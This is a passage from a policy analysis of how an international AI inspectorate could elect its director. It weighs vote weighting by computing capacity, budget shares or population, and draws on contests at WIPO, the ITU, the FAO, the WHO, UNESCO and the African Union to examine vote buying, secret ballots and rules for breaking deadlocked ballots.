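Computing shares could also change faster than members could revise the weights. Suppose the United States has 75 units of capacity, China 15 and all other states 10. If China triples its capacity every year while everyone else doubles theirs, China's share rises from 15% to 28% in two years and to 57% in five. The IMF reviews its quotas at least every five years. On that schedule, the United States would still have 75% of the votes, and control of the director's post, when China overtook it in capacity after four years. Annual revisions would avoid this, but control of the post could then pass from one power to the other during a director's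 term.

Governments would also have to agree on what to count. If data centres counted towards the country where they stand, a Gulf state could gain votes by hosting American companies. If they counted towards the owner's country, those votes would go to the United States. A state could keep obsolete chips running, or declare chips that it hardly used, to raise its total. Worse, an agreement that limited AI development would give states more votes for building more capacity.

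States under inspection normally want to declare too little. The incentive would push against this, because a government that hid a data centre would lose the votes it carried. But a government planning a secret training run would be unlikely to reveal it for a few more votes.

The most serious problem is that the inspectorate would probably have to verify the figures itself. A director seeking a second term would then oversee the count that determined how many votes each government had on the reappointment. The pressure on these figures would be much greater than the pressure that distorted a business ranking. An outside body could do the counting, but governments would then compete to control it.

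Budget contributions are easier to verify. They depend mainly on national income, so an AI boom would affect them only as far as it made a country richer. On the UN's scale, China's share rose from 7.9% in 2016–2018 to 20% in 2025–2027, while the US share is capped at 22%. If votes were weighted by these shares and a candidate needed two-thirds of them, the two countries could block a candidate together but not alone.

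Voluntary payments should not count towards a state's votes, because votes would be too cheap. If an inspectorate cost $500 million a year and votes were proportional to money paid in, 1% of the votes would cost about $5 million. An AI power could buy a commanding share for less than the price of one large data centre. The IMF avoids this by having its members set quotas collectively, so China can't gain votes just by paying more.

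Population is the hardest measure to manipulate and has the least to do with AI. If votes were weighted by population, India would have the most, slightly more than China, and the United States would have less than a quarter as many as either. An American government is unlikely to accept so small a share in a body that inspects American companies.

A larger share of basic votes would reduce the effect of any of these measures. If 30 members shared half of all votes equally and the other half followed computing capacity, the United States would have about 39% and China 9%. Under a simple majority rule, the United States could no longer choose a director alone, but it would need only six of the 28 states other than China, assuming those 28 had equal capacity. Under a two-thirds rule, it would have a veto.

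### Does weighting keep a great power inside?

The best argument for weighted votes is that an AI power may refuse to join, or may leave, if its vote counts no more than a small state's. American behaviour gives this some support. In January 2026, the Trump administration took the United States out of the World Health Organization, where each member has one vote. Three months later, the United States told the IMF's ministerial committee that it remained committed to a strong IMF based on quotas.

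The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the voting rule, because both financial institutions are based in Washington, lend to countries the United States wants to influence, and don't inspect American companies. The American commitment also has limits. In June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, civil servants were filling the American seats on both boards because no Senate-confirmed officials were in place.

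China stayed in the IMF and the World Bank with fewer votes than its economy would justify, but it also built a rival bank where it has a veto. A rival inspectorate would do much more damage than a rival development bank, because each AI power could submit to the one it controlled. Weights that reflected the American lead in computing might therefore lead the United States to join and China to stay out.

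Drafters could avoid measuring anything by giving the two AI powers equal, fixed weights. Suppose each has 20% of the votes, 28 other states share the remaining 60% equally, and a director needs two-thirds of all votes. An AI power could block a candidate more easily, with seven allies instead of the ten it would need if each of the 30 states had one vote. Imposing a candidate against its rival's opposition would be harder, requiring the support of 22 of the other 28 states instead of 19. The two AI powers could also block any candidate together without other allies, which they could not do with one vote each.

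## How have the United States and China fought over the heads of UN agencies?

In most of the UN's fifteen specialised agencies, the United States and China have one vote each and no veto. By March 2020 Chinese nationals headed four of the fifteen, and no other country led more than one. The four were the agencies for food, industrial development, telecommunications and civil aviation, according to Manson and Riordan (2020) in *US-backed candidate nominated to lead UN body after anti-China campaign*. A State Department official told them that losing the food agency's election in 2019 was a "wake-up call". The Trump administration set out to stop China from winning the leadership of a fifth agency.

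### The World Intellectual Property Organization

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) runs the international system for filing patents. It holds an average of 250,000 applications for around 18 months before they become public. Its head is responsible for other countries' industrial secrets, as the head of an AI inspectorate would be, although WIPO does not carry out inspections.

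WIPO's Coordination Committee, a governing board of 83 states, nominates the Director General. Its members vote in secret, and a nominee needs only a simple majority of the votes cast (Wendland, 2026, *WIPO’s Director General for the Next Six Years Nominated*). States behind on their contributions can still vote, so a country can't gain votes by paying an ally's arrears. The assembly then confirms the nominee, and it had never rejected one since WIPO's creation in 1967.

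China's candidate to lead the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) in 2020 was Wang Binying, a deputy head who had worked there for 28 years. The United States had no candidate of its own and backed Daren Tang, who ran Singapore's intellectual property office. The State Department made defeating Wang a top priority, and Mike Pompeo, then Secretary of State, had made clear that a Chinese citizen must not get the job, according to Taipei Times (2020). The United States based its case on accusations that China steals technology, which Beijing denied, rather than on anything Wang had done at WIPO. James Pooley, a former deputy head of the agency, warned that a determined Director General could probably get past the technical safeguards on unpublished patents.

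The committee met on 4 March and finished in one of the two days it had set aside. Kazakhstan's candidate withdrew before the voting, leaving five candidates. IPWatchdog (2020) reported that Tang led the first round with 37 votes, five short of a majority of all 83 members. According to WIPO, the Peruvian candidate came last and was eliminated under the rules, and the Colombian and Ghanaian candidates withdrew. Tang won the second round by 55 votes to 28.

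Under the two-thirds rule that the IAEA's Board uses, Tang would have fallen one vote short of the 56 he needed out of 83 on that ballot. Wang's 28 supporters would have been just enough to block him, as long as they stayed together. A single abstention among them would have elected him, as one did for Amano in 2009. The simple majority rule avoided a deadlock at WIPO, but it also made the post easier to capture. Wang needed only 42 votes, so she would have won if 14 of Tang's supporters had switched to her.

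China accepted the result. Its ambassador in Geneva, Chen Xu, said it was "not a defeat", according to AP (2020). He also congratulated Tang and promised that China would stay active in WIPO (Zhang (2020), in *Singaporean nominated as IP body chief*). Tang later kept Wang as one of his four deputies and made an American another. The committee has to approve the deputies, so a new head has good reason to offer something to the side that lost.

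The post of WIPO director general came up again in 2026, and neither power fought over it. Tang's only opponent was Johanny Stanley Joseph, a Haitian lawyer. All 83 committee members, including the United States and China, voted on 12 February, and Tang won by 81 votes to two, according to WIPO's *Nomination to the Post of Director General* (2026). The ballot was secret, but China very probably supported Tang, since only two members voted against him. China's ambassador, a vice-chair of the committee, had helped to arrange the vote. In April the assembly reappointed Tang by acclamation until September 2032, according to WIPO's *Draft General Report* (2026).

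An AI power that lost a vote on an inspectorate's director might be less accommodating. By WIPO's count, China accounted for nearly half of all patent filings worldwide in the year before the 2020 election. Boycotting WIPO would have hurt Chinese companies, which need a working international system to protect their inventions abroad. An AI power would get much less direct benefit from having its data centres inspected, so it would have less to lose by refusing to work with a director it had opposed.

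### Telecommunications, aviation and industry

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) coordinates the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits and sets technical standards. All its member states can vote for the Secretary-General at a conference held every four years. Houlin Zhao, a Chinese engineer who had long worked at the ITU, ran unopposed in 2014 and 2018 and served two terms. Godement was not surprised that a Chinese national ran the agency, given China's huge investment in telecommunications (*China and the UN System*, 2020).

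Zhao could not stand again in 2022. On 29 September members elected Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American who headed the ITU's development bureau, over Rashid Ismailov of Russia by 139 votes to 25. ITU (2022) lists 172 states present and voting and a required majority of 83. The two candidates' votes add up to only 164, and 83 is a majority of 164, so the ITU evidently excluded the other eight ballots when it calculated the majority.

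The size of her victory is weak evidence of how a US candidate would do against a Chinese one, because China had no candidate and her Russian opponent stood seven months after Russia invaded Ukraine.

Bogdan-Martin won a second term in Doha on 12 November 2026. She had no challenger and received 164 of the 173 votes cast, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. Neenan's *Bogdan-Martin Re-Elected to Lead ITU* (2026) describes her as the US government's preferred candidate. Four days later, the same conference also re-elected China to the ITU's 48-member Council and Cheng Jianjun to the board of twelve experts that helps settle disputes over radio interference. Xinhua's *中国成功连任国际电信联盟理事国* (2026) reports that Cheng is due to chair that board in 2027.

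Filling many posts at one conference gives each power a chance to win some of them, which makes losing the top one easier to accept. An inspectorate could likewise elect its director and the chairs of its technical panels at the same meeting. This would also encourage members to trade one post for another, and chairing a panel that judges whether a model is dangerous may matter as much to an AI power as holding the director's office.

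Chinese nationals also stepped down as heads of two other agencies in 2021, each after two terms. Juan Carlos Salazar of Colombia succeeded Fang Liu at the International Civil Aviation Organization, and Gerd Müller of Germany succeeded Li Yong, a former Chinese vice-minister of finance, at the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO). Chinese nationals had headed four agencies in March 2020, but only the food agency still had a Chinese head once Bogdan-Martin took office in January 2023. The other three Chinese heads left when their terms ended, and none was voted out.

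### What each side did, and what each accuses the other of

The United States campaigned against Wang mostly in public. In January 2020 the State Department confirmed that Mark Lambert, a career diplomat, would work on countering the "malign influences" of China and others at the UN (Reuters' *US tasks State Department official Mark Lambert to counter China’s ‘malign influence’*). Lambert flew to Geneva for the WIPO vote. Three weeks before the vote, Pompeo said the United States was "engaged in lots of conversations" about the choice, and Peter Navarro, a White House trade adviser, wrote in the *Financial Times* that a Chinese head of WIPO would be "a terrible mistake".

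Backing Tang instead of an American was probably the most effective part of the US campaign, because governments that would not have wanted an American to run WIPO could vote for Singapore's candidate. Swissinfo reported that other Western countries and Japan also backed him. This suggests coordinated voting, although no published record shows how any government voted. Singapore also lobbied hard. Even in 2026, when he won by 81 votes to two, Tang thanked three of its ministers for their part in the campaign.

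The two governments dispute whether the United States also made threats. Chen Xu said the United States had warned small and medium-sized countries that if they voted for Wang, they could weaken their relations with Washington or lose World Bank and IMF loans (AP's *China slams US over 'attack' on its candidate to UN body*). China Daily (2020) reported that the Chinese foreign ministry spoke of threats to cut aid under the slogan "anyone but Chinese". The United States denied threatening to withhold the loans, and China named no country that had received such a threat. The United States on its own could not have blocked an ordinary loan from either lender, but a government that badly needed one might not have wanted to take the risk.

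The main accusation against China is that it pays for support. A White House official told RFA that China "consistently sought to trade financial incentives for votes", including by cancelling debts (RFA's *China's Bid For WIPO Fails*). The usual example is the food agency's 2019 election, when China forgave Cameroon $78 million of debt and Cameroon's candidate then withdrew. Both events are on record, but there is no public evidence that China forgave the debt in exchange for the withdrawal. China has also cancelled debts for many African governments that had no candidate in the race.

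*Strategies of a Rising Power* (Chen, 2025) provides better evidence that China uses money to seek influence in international organisations. The chairs of the African Union and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, rotate among governments, so China cannot choose who gets them. Chen found that governments holding the chair received seven times more in commitments from Chinese government agencies than those that did not. The study covers regional organisations, not UN elections, but it makes the accusation about votes more plausible.

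An inspectorate's treaty could require governments to disclose any new aid, loans or debt relief they give to voting members in the year before an election. This would not stop the payments, many of which have other purposes, but members would know about them when they voted.

### Does the head's nationality matter?

The nationality of an agency's head seems to have little effect on who benefits from the agency's work, though both powers treated it as decisive. In *China's Leadership of IOs*, Arias and Hulvey (2024) collected data on 12,481 projects run by eleven UN agencies between 1988 and 2022. They found little sign that projects moved towards China's partners or away from its rivals after a Chinese national took charge.

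They also ran an experiment with staff of international organisations to see whether officials try to please their head. Staff might guess what a head wants from the head's nationality, or respond to preferences the head states openly. Neither the head's nationality nor the stated preferences biased their decisions.

The same study suggests that China can improve its reputation by leading the UN. A survey experiment in Brazil and France found this effect in France, where people were more sceptical of China to begin with. Chinese leadership also made the UN seem less legitimate. American leadership did too, a result Arias and Hulvey had not expected. If people react the same way to an AI inspectorate, a Chinese or American director would make its findings less credible, even when they were sound.

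The evidence on staffing is less reassuring. In 25 UN agencies between 1996 and 2022, countries tended to gain professional staff when one of their nationals was in charge, partly because they also gave the agency more voluntary funding. Countries with close ties to the head's home country also gained staff. An AI power could therefore benefit from having a director from an allied country, even if American and Chinese directors were banned.

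The findings on development projects apply poorly to an inspectorate. Many people handle each project, and a head who wanted to favour a friend would have to redirect a large number of projects to make a visible difference. The director of an inspectorate might need to influence only one investigation, and a dataset of thousands of projects would not reveal a single favour of that kind, however important.

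### What a state loses by leaving

Under a simple majority, neither power could keep any of these posts empty by refusing to accept the winner. But a state that dislikes an agency's leadership can still stop paying or leave, and the United States has done both at the World Health Organization (WHO).

In 2020 the Trump administration accused the WHO of being a propaganda tool for China and paused American funding. The agency's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, is Ethiopian, but he had been criticized for praising China's response to COVID-19. Trump ordered a withdrawal in January 2025, citing the WHO's handling of the pandemic, the size of American payments, and a failure to show independence from the political influence of member states. The United States left a year later. Appointing a director from a third country would therefore not protect an AI inspectorate if one AI power came to believe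 that its rival had captured it.

The United States is also due to leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural and educational agency, at the end of December 2026. In January 2026 Trump ordered the country to withdraw from 66 more international bodies, including UN Women and the UN Population Fund. His administration has also stopped funding the UN's agency for Palestinian refugees.

These departures affect elections less than their number suggests. The UN Secretary-General appoints the heads of UN Women, the Population Fund and the refugee agency, so the United States had no vote on those posts to lose. It loses its vote at UNESCO and at the WHO, whose members are due to choose Tedros's successor in 2027. It remains in WIPO and the ITU. Its withdrawals elsewhere did not prevent Bogdan-Martin's re-election in November, but she was an unopposed incumbent, so the result shows little about their effect.

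Godement argued in 2020 that the United States would have more power to balance China at the UN if it were not withdrawing from the organization. For example, the United States left UNIDO in 1996, so it had no vote when members chose Li Yong in 2013. An AI power that left an inspectorate over one director would likewise have no say in choosing the next, and the remaining members might pick someone it liked even less. That should make a government hesitate to leave, but only if it expects to want to return.

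## Does a secret ballot of the whole membership protect the choice?

Governments voted in secret in the recent UN agency elections that drew accusations of threats and debt relief. A state that can't see how another government voted can't reliably reward or punish it, so secrecy ought to make votes harder to buy. Secrecy also keeps citizens from learning how their own government voted, and allies from learning whether it voted as promised.

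### Buying a vote that nobody can see

Suppose an AI power offers a small state $50 million in aid for its vote on an inspectorate's director, and the small state would pay $20 million to have a different director. The small state will accept the offer if the vote is public. With a secret ballot, it can promise its vote, vote for the other candidate and keep the aid unless the AI power finds out. It is better off keeping its promise only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 40%.

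A vote buyer can succeed just by making voters doubt that the ballot is secret. Ascencio and Chang (2024), in *Does vote buying undermine confidence in ballot secrecy?*, use a theoretical model and an experiment to argue that the offer itself can create this doubt. An offer from a superpower would be especially unsettling, because a small government might suspect that American or Chinese intelligence could read the instructions it sends its delegate, however well the organisers guard the ballot box.

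Some voters also keep a bargain when nobody can check how they voted. Murugesan and Tyran (2023), reviewing research on vote buying, include reciprocity among the reasons it works. Governments also have a practical reason to keep the bargain, since they will need the same patron's help again.

Open voting may also have drawbacks. In Guerra and Justesen's (2022) laboratory experiment on vote buying, open ballots made people less willing to contribute to public goods, while vote-buying campaigns did not. These studies deal with individual voters, though, whereas a delegate votes on a government's instructions. Secrecy may even create a risk that individual voters don't face, because a delegate could take a bribe and ignore those instructions without the government knowing.

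The case for open voting is stronger for governments than for citizens. Elklit's *Why Ballot Secrecy Still Matters* identifies three main purposes of ballot secrecy: protecting the privacy of political beliefs, discouraging coercion and preventing vote buying. A government acting for its citizens has little claim to that privacy, but its vote can still be coerced or bought. WHO's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) defends the organization's secret ballot as a way for member states to choose "freely and independently". If a treaty gives citizens proof of how their government voted, an AI power gets the same proof and could use it to enforce a threat or a bribe.

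### The Food and Agriculture Organization in 2019

All members of the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) elect its Director-General by secret ballot, with one vote each. The candidate with the fewest votes drops out after each round until someone wins a majority of the votes cast. In 2019, five candidates initially stood, but those from Cameroon and India withdrew before the vote.

On 23 June Qu Dongyu, China's vice-minister of agriculture, won in the first round with 108 of 191 votes (Lynch and Gramer 2019, *Outfoxed and Outgunned*). Catherine Geslain-Lanéelle of France, whom the European Union supported, received 71, and Davit Kirvalidze of Georgia, whom the United States favoured, received 12.

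Qu received 12 more votes than the 96 he needed. If 13 of his supporters had chosen Geslain-Lanéelle instead, he would have had 95 votes and the contest would have gone to a second round. If Kirvalidze had then been eliminated and all his votes had gone to her, she would have won by 96 to 95. Inducements that changed the votes of only 13 governments could therefore have decided the election.

It is not known whether they did. Lynch and Gramer report allegations that China threatened economic retaliation against smaller and developing countries that opposed it, as well as the accusation about Cameroon's debt. Devex reports that the journal *Nature* regretted "behind-the-scenes bargaining" and cited reports that China had used its Belt and Road investments to win votes. In *The world deserves a Chinese FAO director-general* (2019), the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN presented Chinese leadership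 of UN agencies as a natural result of China's growing share of the world economy and its contributions to the UN.

Qu had other advantages. The outgoing head, José Graziano da Silva of Brazil, openly preferred him, according to South China Morning Post's *Why does new Chinese head of UN food agency feed US suspicion?*. Qu's opponents were divided, and many working-level American officials would rather have backed the French candidate. The two losing candidates together had 83 votes, 13 short of a majority, although a united campaign might have attracted more.

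The American forecast is the best sign that secrecy had some effect. US diplomats initially expected at least 60 votes for Kirvalidze, five times as many as he got. They may have misjudged the race, but some governments may also have given Washington encouraging answers and then voted as they liked. Secrecy protected delegates from the United States as well as from China, and an informal American paper had reminded them before the election that it protected each vote.

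Governments can still say how they voted. After the election, sources in the Italian prime minister's office said that Italy had supported Geslain-Lanéelle and had told both France and China beforehand, according to ANSA's *Italy voted for French candidate* (2019). Italy's allies and citizens could not check this, because a secret ballot leaves no record of how each country voted.

### How a photograph defeats secrecy

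Some critics of the 2019 election also allege that delegates were asked to photograph their ballot papers. This allegation is poorly documented and may be untrue, but the method would work. A delegate photographs the marked paper in the booth and later shows the picture to whoever is buying the vote. The buyer can then wait for proof before paying, as it could if the vote were public.

Once some delegates can supply a photograph of their marked ballot, the others lose their protection too, because a threatened government with no photograph to show will look as if it voted the wrong way. The voting procedure therefore needs to prevent delegates from proving how they voted, even if they want to.

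FAO's *Secret ballot vote for the election of the Director-General* (2023) describes precautions for its next election that would make this difficult. Delegates had to hand over phones and tablets before entering the voting area, and got them back only after depositing their ballots. Two tellers from member states supervised the vote and the count. The people counting the votes also gave up their devices and had a duty not to disclose anything that might reveal how a country had voted.

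A small hidden camera could still get past such checks. An inspectorate could let delegates exchange a marked paper for a blank one before voting, and have officials destroy the marked one. A photograph of a marked paper would then not prove how the delegate voted. Officials should reject papers with extra marks, because a delegate could use an agreed mark to show someone at the count which vote was theirs.

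A secret ballot does not hide who is absent. At the FAO, delegates come forward to vote as officials call their countries' names, so everyone can see who is missing. If an inspectorate needs a majority of all its members to elect a director, a state that wants to block a candidate can pay others to stay away and check that they did. If it counts only votes cast, a state backing a candidate can pay opponents to stay away. In a two-candidate race decided by simple majority, each absence shifts the margin by half as much as a changed vote, but the buyer can verify the absence.

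A candidate's withdrawal is just as visible. If China did cancel debt to get Cameroon's candidate to withdraw, the secret ballot did not prevent the deal. A treaty could limit such deals by barring withdrawals in the last few weeks before the vote, although a government could still tell its candidate to stop campaigning.

The FAO's rules require a secret ballot rather than acclamation, even when there is only one candidate. In 2023 the incumbent, Qu, had no opponent and won 168 of 182 votes, according to Welthungerhilfe's *The United Nations and China's Rise*. A few governments could thus refuse to support him without objecting in public.

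### The World Health Organization opens up the vote

The World Health Organization (WHO) used to leave the real choice of its Director-General to its Executive Board, which now has 34 members. The board sent one name to the assembly of all member states, which always confirmed it, according to the legal scholar Gian Luca Burci in the Global Health Centre's *WHO DG Election*. From 2006 some regional groups demanded that the post rotate among WHO's regions. Others refused, and after an acute crisis at the 2010 assembly, member states rewrote the procedure in 2012 and 2013. The board now nominates up to three candidates by secret ballot, and the whole membership chooses among them, also by secret ballot.

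The first contested election under these rules took place on 23 May 2017. WHO did not release the counts, but Ravelo (2017), in *The next WHO director-general is Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus*, published leaked figures:

| Round | Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus (Ethiopia) | David Nabarro (United Kingdom) | Sania Nishtar (Pakistan) | Votes needed to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95 | 52 | 38 | 124 (two-thirds of votes cast) |
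| Second | 121 | 62 | Eliminated | 122 (two-thirds of votes cast) |
| Third | 133 | 50 | Eliminated | 98 (a majority of all 194 members) |

If the figures are right, Tedros was one vote short in the second round. Having the whole membership vote probably did not change the winner, since he had also led the board's ballots in January. But it gave him the votes of most member states, which a board of 34 could not have done.

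The leak also raises doubts about the precautions. *Longest, Biggest World Health Assembly Ever Set To Open* (Saez, 2017) reported that an official had said delegates' phones were "expected to be switched off", and that journalists doubted ministers would comply. Intellectual Property Watch (2017) published the totals of the first two rounds while the third was under way. Those totals did not reveal any government's vote, but someone got them out of a closed room during the election, and a photographed ballot might have got out the same way.

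### The contest to succeed Tedros

Tedros ran unopposed in 2022, so the current election is only the second real test of the reform. *China Confirms Song Li's WHO Leadership Bid* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that China confirmed on 8 October 2026 that it had nominated Song Li, an official of its National Health Commission. Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Belgium, Spain, Indonesia and Botswana back the other six candidates.

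The Geneva Learning Foundation's *First Candidates' Forum for the election of the WHO Director-General* (2026) is a transcript of the 18 November event where candidates faced questions. The board will cut the field to five and then to no more than three at its session from 25 January to 2 February 2027. A second forum follows in March, the assembly votes in May, and the winner takes office on 16 August.

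KEI's *WHO Director-General elections* (2026) also lists China, Saudi Arabia and Spain as board members, so they can help decide which rivals their own candidates will face. Each board member votes for three of the five shortlisted candidates, and a candidate needs votes from a majority of those voting to reach the final list. If all 34 vote, any 17 can keep a candidate off that list by not voting for them. An AI power with that many allies on an inspectorate's board could quietly exclude a strict candidate before the assembly voted.

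The reform still makes it harder to impose a candidate. Under the old procedure, a majority of the board could in effect choose the head. Now that majority's candidate must also win a second ballot against up to two others. The rules allow the board to nominate fewer than three people in exceptional circumstances, for instance when only one or two are standing. Drafters copying this system should require at least two names whenever two or more candidates remain, or a board majority might use the exception to restore the old arrangement.

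WHO already asks countries that nominate candidates to disclose grants and aid to other members during the campaign and the two years before it, which could expose vote buying (*Process for the election of the Director-General*). But Sassmannshausen (2026) points out in *WHO Sets Out Timetable and Ethical Guardrails for Election of New Director-General* that the code of conduct is not legally binding and relies on self-reporting without independent audits. The request also applies only to countries that nominate a candidate, so a similar rule at WIPO would have missed any American inducements for Tang.

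### Is a board cheaper to buy than an assembly?

Tedros won the last round by 133 votes to 50. To reverse that result, a state would have had to win over 42 of his supporters. On a board of 34 that split in the same proportion, about 25 to nine, it would have needed to win over only nine. At $20 million a vote, the state would have paid $840 million in the assembly and $180 million on the board.

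An AI power could afford either sum, so the number of deals is probably a greater obstacle than the cost. If each government it approaches has a 5% chance of exposing the offer, the chance that at least one offer becomes public is 37% with nine approaches and 88% with 42.

A board member can also charge more for its vote because that vote is more likely to be decisive, while an assembly has many more members that an AI power could win over cheaply. A debt cancellation too small to interest a large economy can matter a great deal to a poor one, and each has one vote.

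A board may still include the members most exposed to such offers. WHO's current board includes Bhutan, Haiti and the Solomon Islands. Cullinan (2026), in *WHO Executive Board Adopts Process For Election Of Next Director General*, notes that the Central African Republic, South Sudan and Mozambique, three of the ten poorest countries, will help to choose the finalists. But poverty doesn't show that a government will sell its vote. A poor country may have its own reasons to want a director from the developing world, and African support for Tedros can be explained without bribes.

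Secrecy also works less well on a small board. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Vote Buying* (2023) explains that in a small enough group, a buyer can work out from the totals how individuals voted. Suppose an AI power has promises from ten members of a board of fifteen and knows that the other five will oppose its candidate. If the candidate gets only nine votes, the AI power knows that one of the ten broke its promise. It can also promise in advance to pay all ten only if the candidate gets ten votes, which gives each of them a reason to comply even though the AI power never learns who cheated. In an assembly of 194 with dozens of undecided governments, a buyer could not detect one broken promise from the total.

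The Security Council's straw polls in 2026 leaked, and they gave even less protection when the permanent members used red ballots, which distinguished their votes from the rest. An inspectorate without vetoes would have no reason to use coloured ballots.

### What secrecy could do for an AI inspectorate

A secret ballot would be most useful to a government that wanted a strict director but depended on an AI power for chips, loans or defence. The government could vote for that director and deny it. An assembly vote would protect the government better than a board vote would, if delegates could not take phones into the booth and the board could not narrow the choice to one candidate.

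A secret ballot doesn't protect the choice against a veto, because a state with a veto doesn't need to buy votes, threaten anyone or know how the others voted. In 2020 the United States told the whole WTO that it would not accept Okonjo-Iweala, and hiding the other members' preferences would have made no difference.

Secrecy could even make a veto easier to use. Under consensus, a state that blocks a candidate has to object in public. If members voted by secret ballot and a single "no" were enough to defeat a candidate, an AI power could reject one person after another without admitting it. Drafters who keep a veto should require its holder to use it openly, and reserve the secret ballot for votes that no single state can decide.

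## How can repeated ballots be brought to an end?

A secret ballot lets governments change sides quietly, but it gives them no reason to. If a candidate needs a two-thirds majority on a 35-member board, 12 members who keep voting no can block the election however many ballots are held. A treaty can break this deadlock by changing the candidates, lowering the number of votes required, or making a vacancy less useful to the blocking states.

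### Changing the names on the ballot

Many organisations drop the candidate with the fewest votes after a round. That candidate's supporters then have to choose someone else, and supporters of other weak candidates can see that theirs will be next. But this rule can remove the only candidate able to win. Suppose 15 board members back a candidate close to the United States, 14 back one close to China, and six back a Brazilian whom everybody else would accept. The Brazilian is dropped first, and neither remaining candidate can reach the 24 votes needed to win. Dropping the candidate rejected by the most members would have kept the Brazilian in, but members would need a ballot that let them mark every name.

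The African Union (AU), an organisation of 55 states, drops candidates in stages until one remains. Its assembly elects the Chairperson of the AU Commission, the organisation's executive, by a two-thirds majority. According to *Overview of the AU leadership elections* by ISS, an African think tank, all candidates stand in the first three ballots, the top two stand in up to three more, and then the leader stands alone. If the leader still falls short of two-thirds, the assembly suspends the election.

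*Implications of the AU Commission leadership elections for the AU's standing* (Hailu, 2025) recounts how the AU went through all seven ballots in February 2025. Raila Odinga of Kenya led the first with 20 votes, against 18 for Mahamoud Ali Youssouf of Djibouti and ten for a candidate from Madagascar. By the sixth, Odinga had 22 votes and Youssouf about 26. Odinga then had to withdraw, and Youssouf, standing alone, won with 33 votes while 14 members abstained. Six members were suspended from the AU, so 49 could vote, and 33 was the fewest votes that made two-thirds. Hailu suggests that some of those who abstained wanted to postpone the election. It would have been postponed if one more member had abstained instead of voting for Youssouf.

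About seven governments therefore supported Youssouf only once his rival was off the ballot. They then had to choose between him and nobody, so the effect of a yes-or-no vote depends on what happens when nobody wins.

Reopening nominations can bring back the same two rivals, as it did at the IAEA in 2009. New nominations are more useful if the blocked candidates stay out, as both rivals did at the UN in 1981. A treaty could bar anyone who has lost a yes-or-no vote from standing again. But 12 members of a 35-member board could then permanently eliminate one strict candidate after another until the other members nominated someone more lenient.

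### UNESCO's five ballots

UNESCO allows at most five ballots. Its 58-state Executive Board nominates the Director-General by secret ballot and simple majority, or 30 votes if every member votes. If the first four ballots produce no winner, the fifth is between the top two candidates. UNESCO's assembly of member states then votes on the Board's choice.

| Candidate | Ballot 1 | Ballot 2 | Ballot 3 | Ballot 4 | Ballot 5 |
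|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2009** | | | | | |
| Farouk Hosny (Egypt) | 22 | 23 | 25 | 29 | 27 |
| Irina Bokova (Bulgaria) | 8 | 8 | 13 | 29 | 31 |
| Benita Ferrero-Waldner (Austria) | 7 | 9 | 11 | Withdrawn | – |
| Ivonne Baki (Ecuador) | 7 | 8 | 9 | Withdrawn | – |
| Others and blank | 14 | 10 | 0 | 0 | – |
| **2017** | | | | | |
| Hamad al-Kawari (Qatar) | 19 | 20 | 18 | 22 | 28 |
| Audrey Azoulay (France) | 13 | 13 | 18 | 18 | 30 |
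| Moushira Khattab (Egypt) | 11 | 12 | 13 | 18 | Eliminated |
| Others | 15 | 13 | 9 | 0 | – |

The counts for the first four ballots in 2009 come from a post on an unofficial blog, *4th Round a Tie, Ferrero-Waldner and Baki Withdrew* (2009), and the count for the last comes from The Hindu. For 2017, the first count comes from Gulf Times' *Qatar candidate in the lead to head Unesco* and the second from Egypt Today's *Egypt maintains 3rd rank at UNESCO's second voting round* (2017). Asharq Al-Awsat reported the fourth count, and the third can be worked out from its report if all 58 members chose a candidate.

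The early leader lost both times. The first ballots gave the leader's opponents time to find out which challenger could win, and the approaching limit gave them a reason to unite. When Ferrero-Waldner and Baki withdrew in 2009, 16 of their 20 votes went to Bokova and four to Hosny, assuming nobody else switched. The timing of the cut also mattered, because a run-off between the top two after the second ballot would have eliminated Bokova and left Ferrero-Waldner facing Hosny.

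In 2017 Azoulay and Khattab tied for second place, so UNESCO's Board held an extra run-off between them before the final. Azoulay won it and then beat al-Kawari by two votes. Egypt demanded an inquiry into alleged violations, according to iNFOnews' *The Latest*, but the assembly approved Azoulay by 131 votes to 19, according to DW's *Audrey Azoulay selected as next UNESCO head*.

UNESCO gets a result within days because it requires so little agreement. Two-thirds of its 58-member board would be 39 votes, and both winners fell at least eight votes short of that. An AI inspectorate with the same rule would never have a long vacancy, but on a board of that size, an AI power with 29 supporters could install a director over the objections of every other member.

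### Drawing lots

With an even number of voters, the last ballot can end in a tie. The Hindu reported that UNESCO would have broken such a tie by drawing the winner's name from a hat. *The Fifth and "Final" Round of Voting* (2009), from the same blog, cites a German broadcaster for this but says the assembly would probably have decided. If the reports of a draw were right, UNESCO would have chosen its head by lot had two of Bokova's voters switched sides in 2009, or one of Azoulay's in 2017.

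Drawing lots is reasonable when two candidates have equal support, and bribes or threats cannot affect the draw. It is a poor way to break deadlock under a two-thirds rule. If a board of 35 drew lots between the last two candidates whenever neither reached 24 votes, a candidate with 12 supporters would have an even chance against one with 23, so those 12 members would have no reason to compromise.

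### A threshold that falls

The Catholic Church has tried lowering the threshold on paper. Cardinals traditionally elect the pope in a conclave by a two-thirds majority. In 1996 John Paul II changed the rules so that if a deadlock lasted about 13 days, to the 33rd or 34th ballot, the cardinals could decide how to go on, according to AsiaNews' *Benedict XVI decides future popes will always be elected* (2007). SIR's *Benedict XVI* explains that they could elect a pope by an absolute majority (more than half of all voters) or hold a run-off between the top two candidates, with the same majority required.

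John Paul II received many requests to restore the old two-thirds rule, and his successor, Benedict XVI, did so in June 2007. Benedict's *Normas Nonnullas* (2013) confirmed that a valid election always needs the votes of two-thirds of the cardinals present. After a long deadlock, the cardinals now vote only on the two leading candidates, who cannot vote. The 1996 rule applied to only one conclave, in 2005, which took four ballots, so nobody knows how cardinals would have used it.

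If the threshold drops from two-thirds to a simple majority after the tenth ballot, a simple majority can win by waiting. On a board of 35, 18 members who agree on a candidate can keep voting the same way until their votes are enough. The other 17 can delay the result but can't change it, so the two-thirds rule doesn't protect them.

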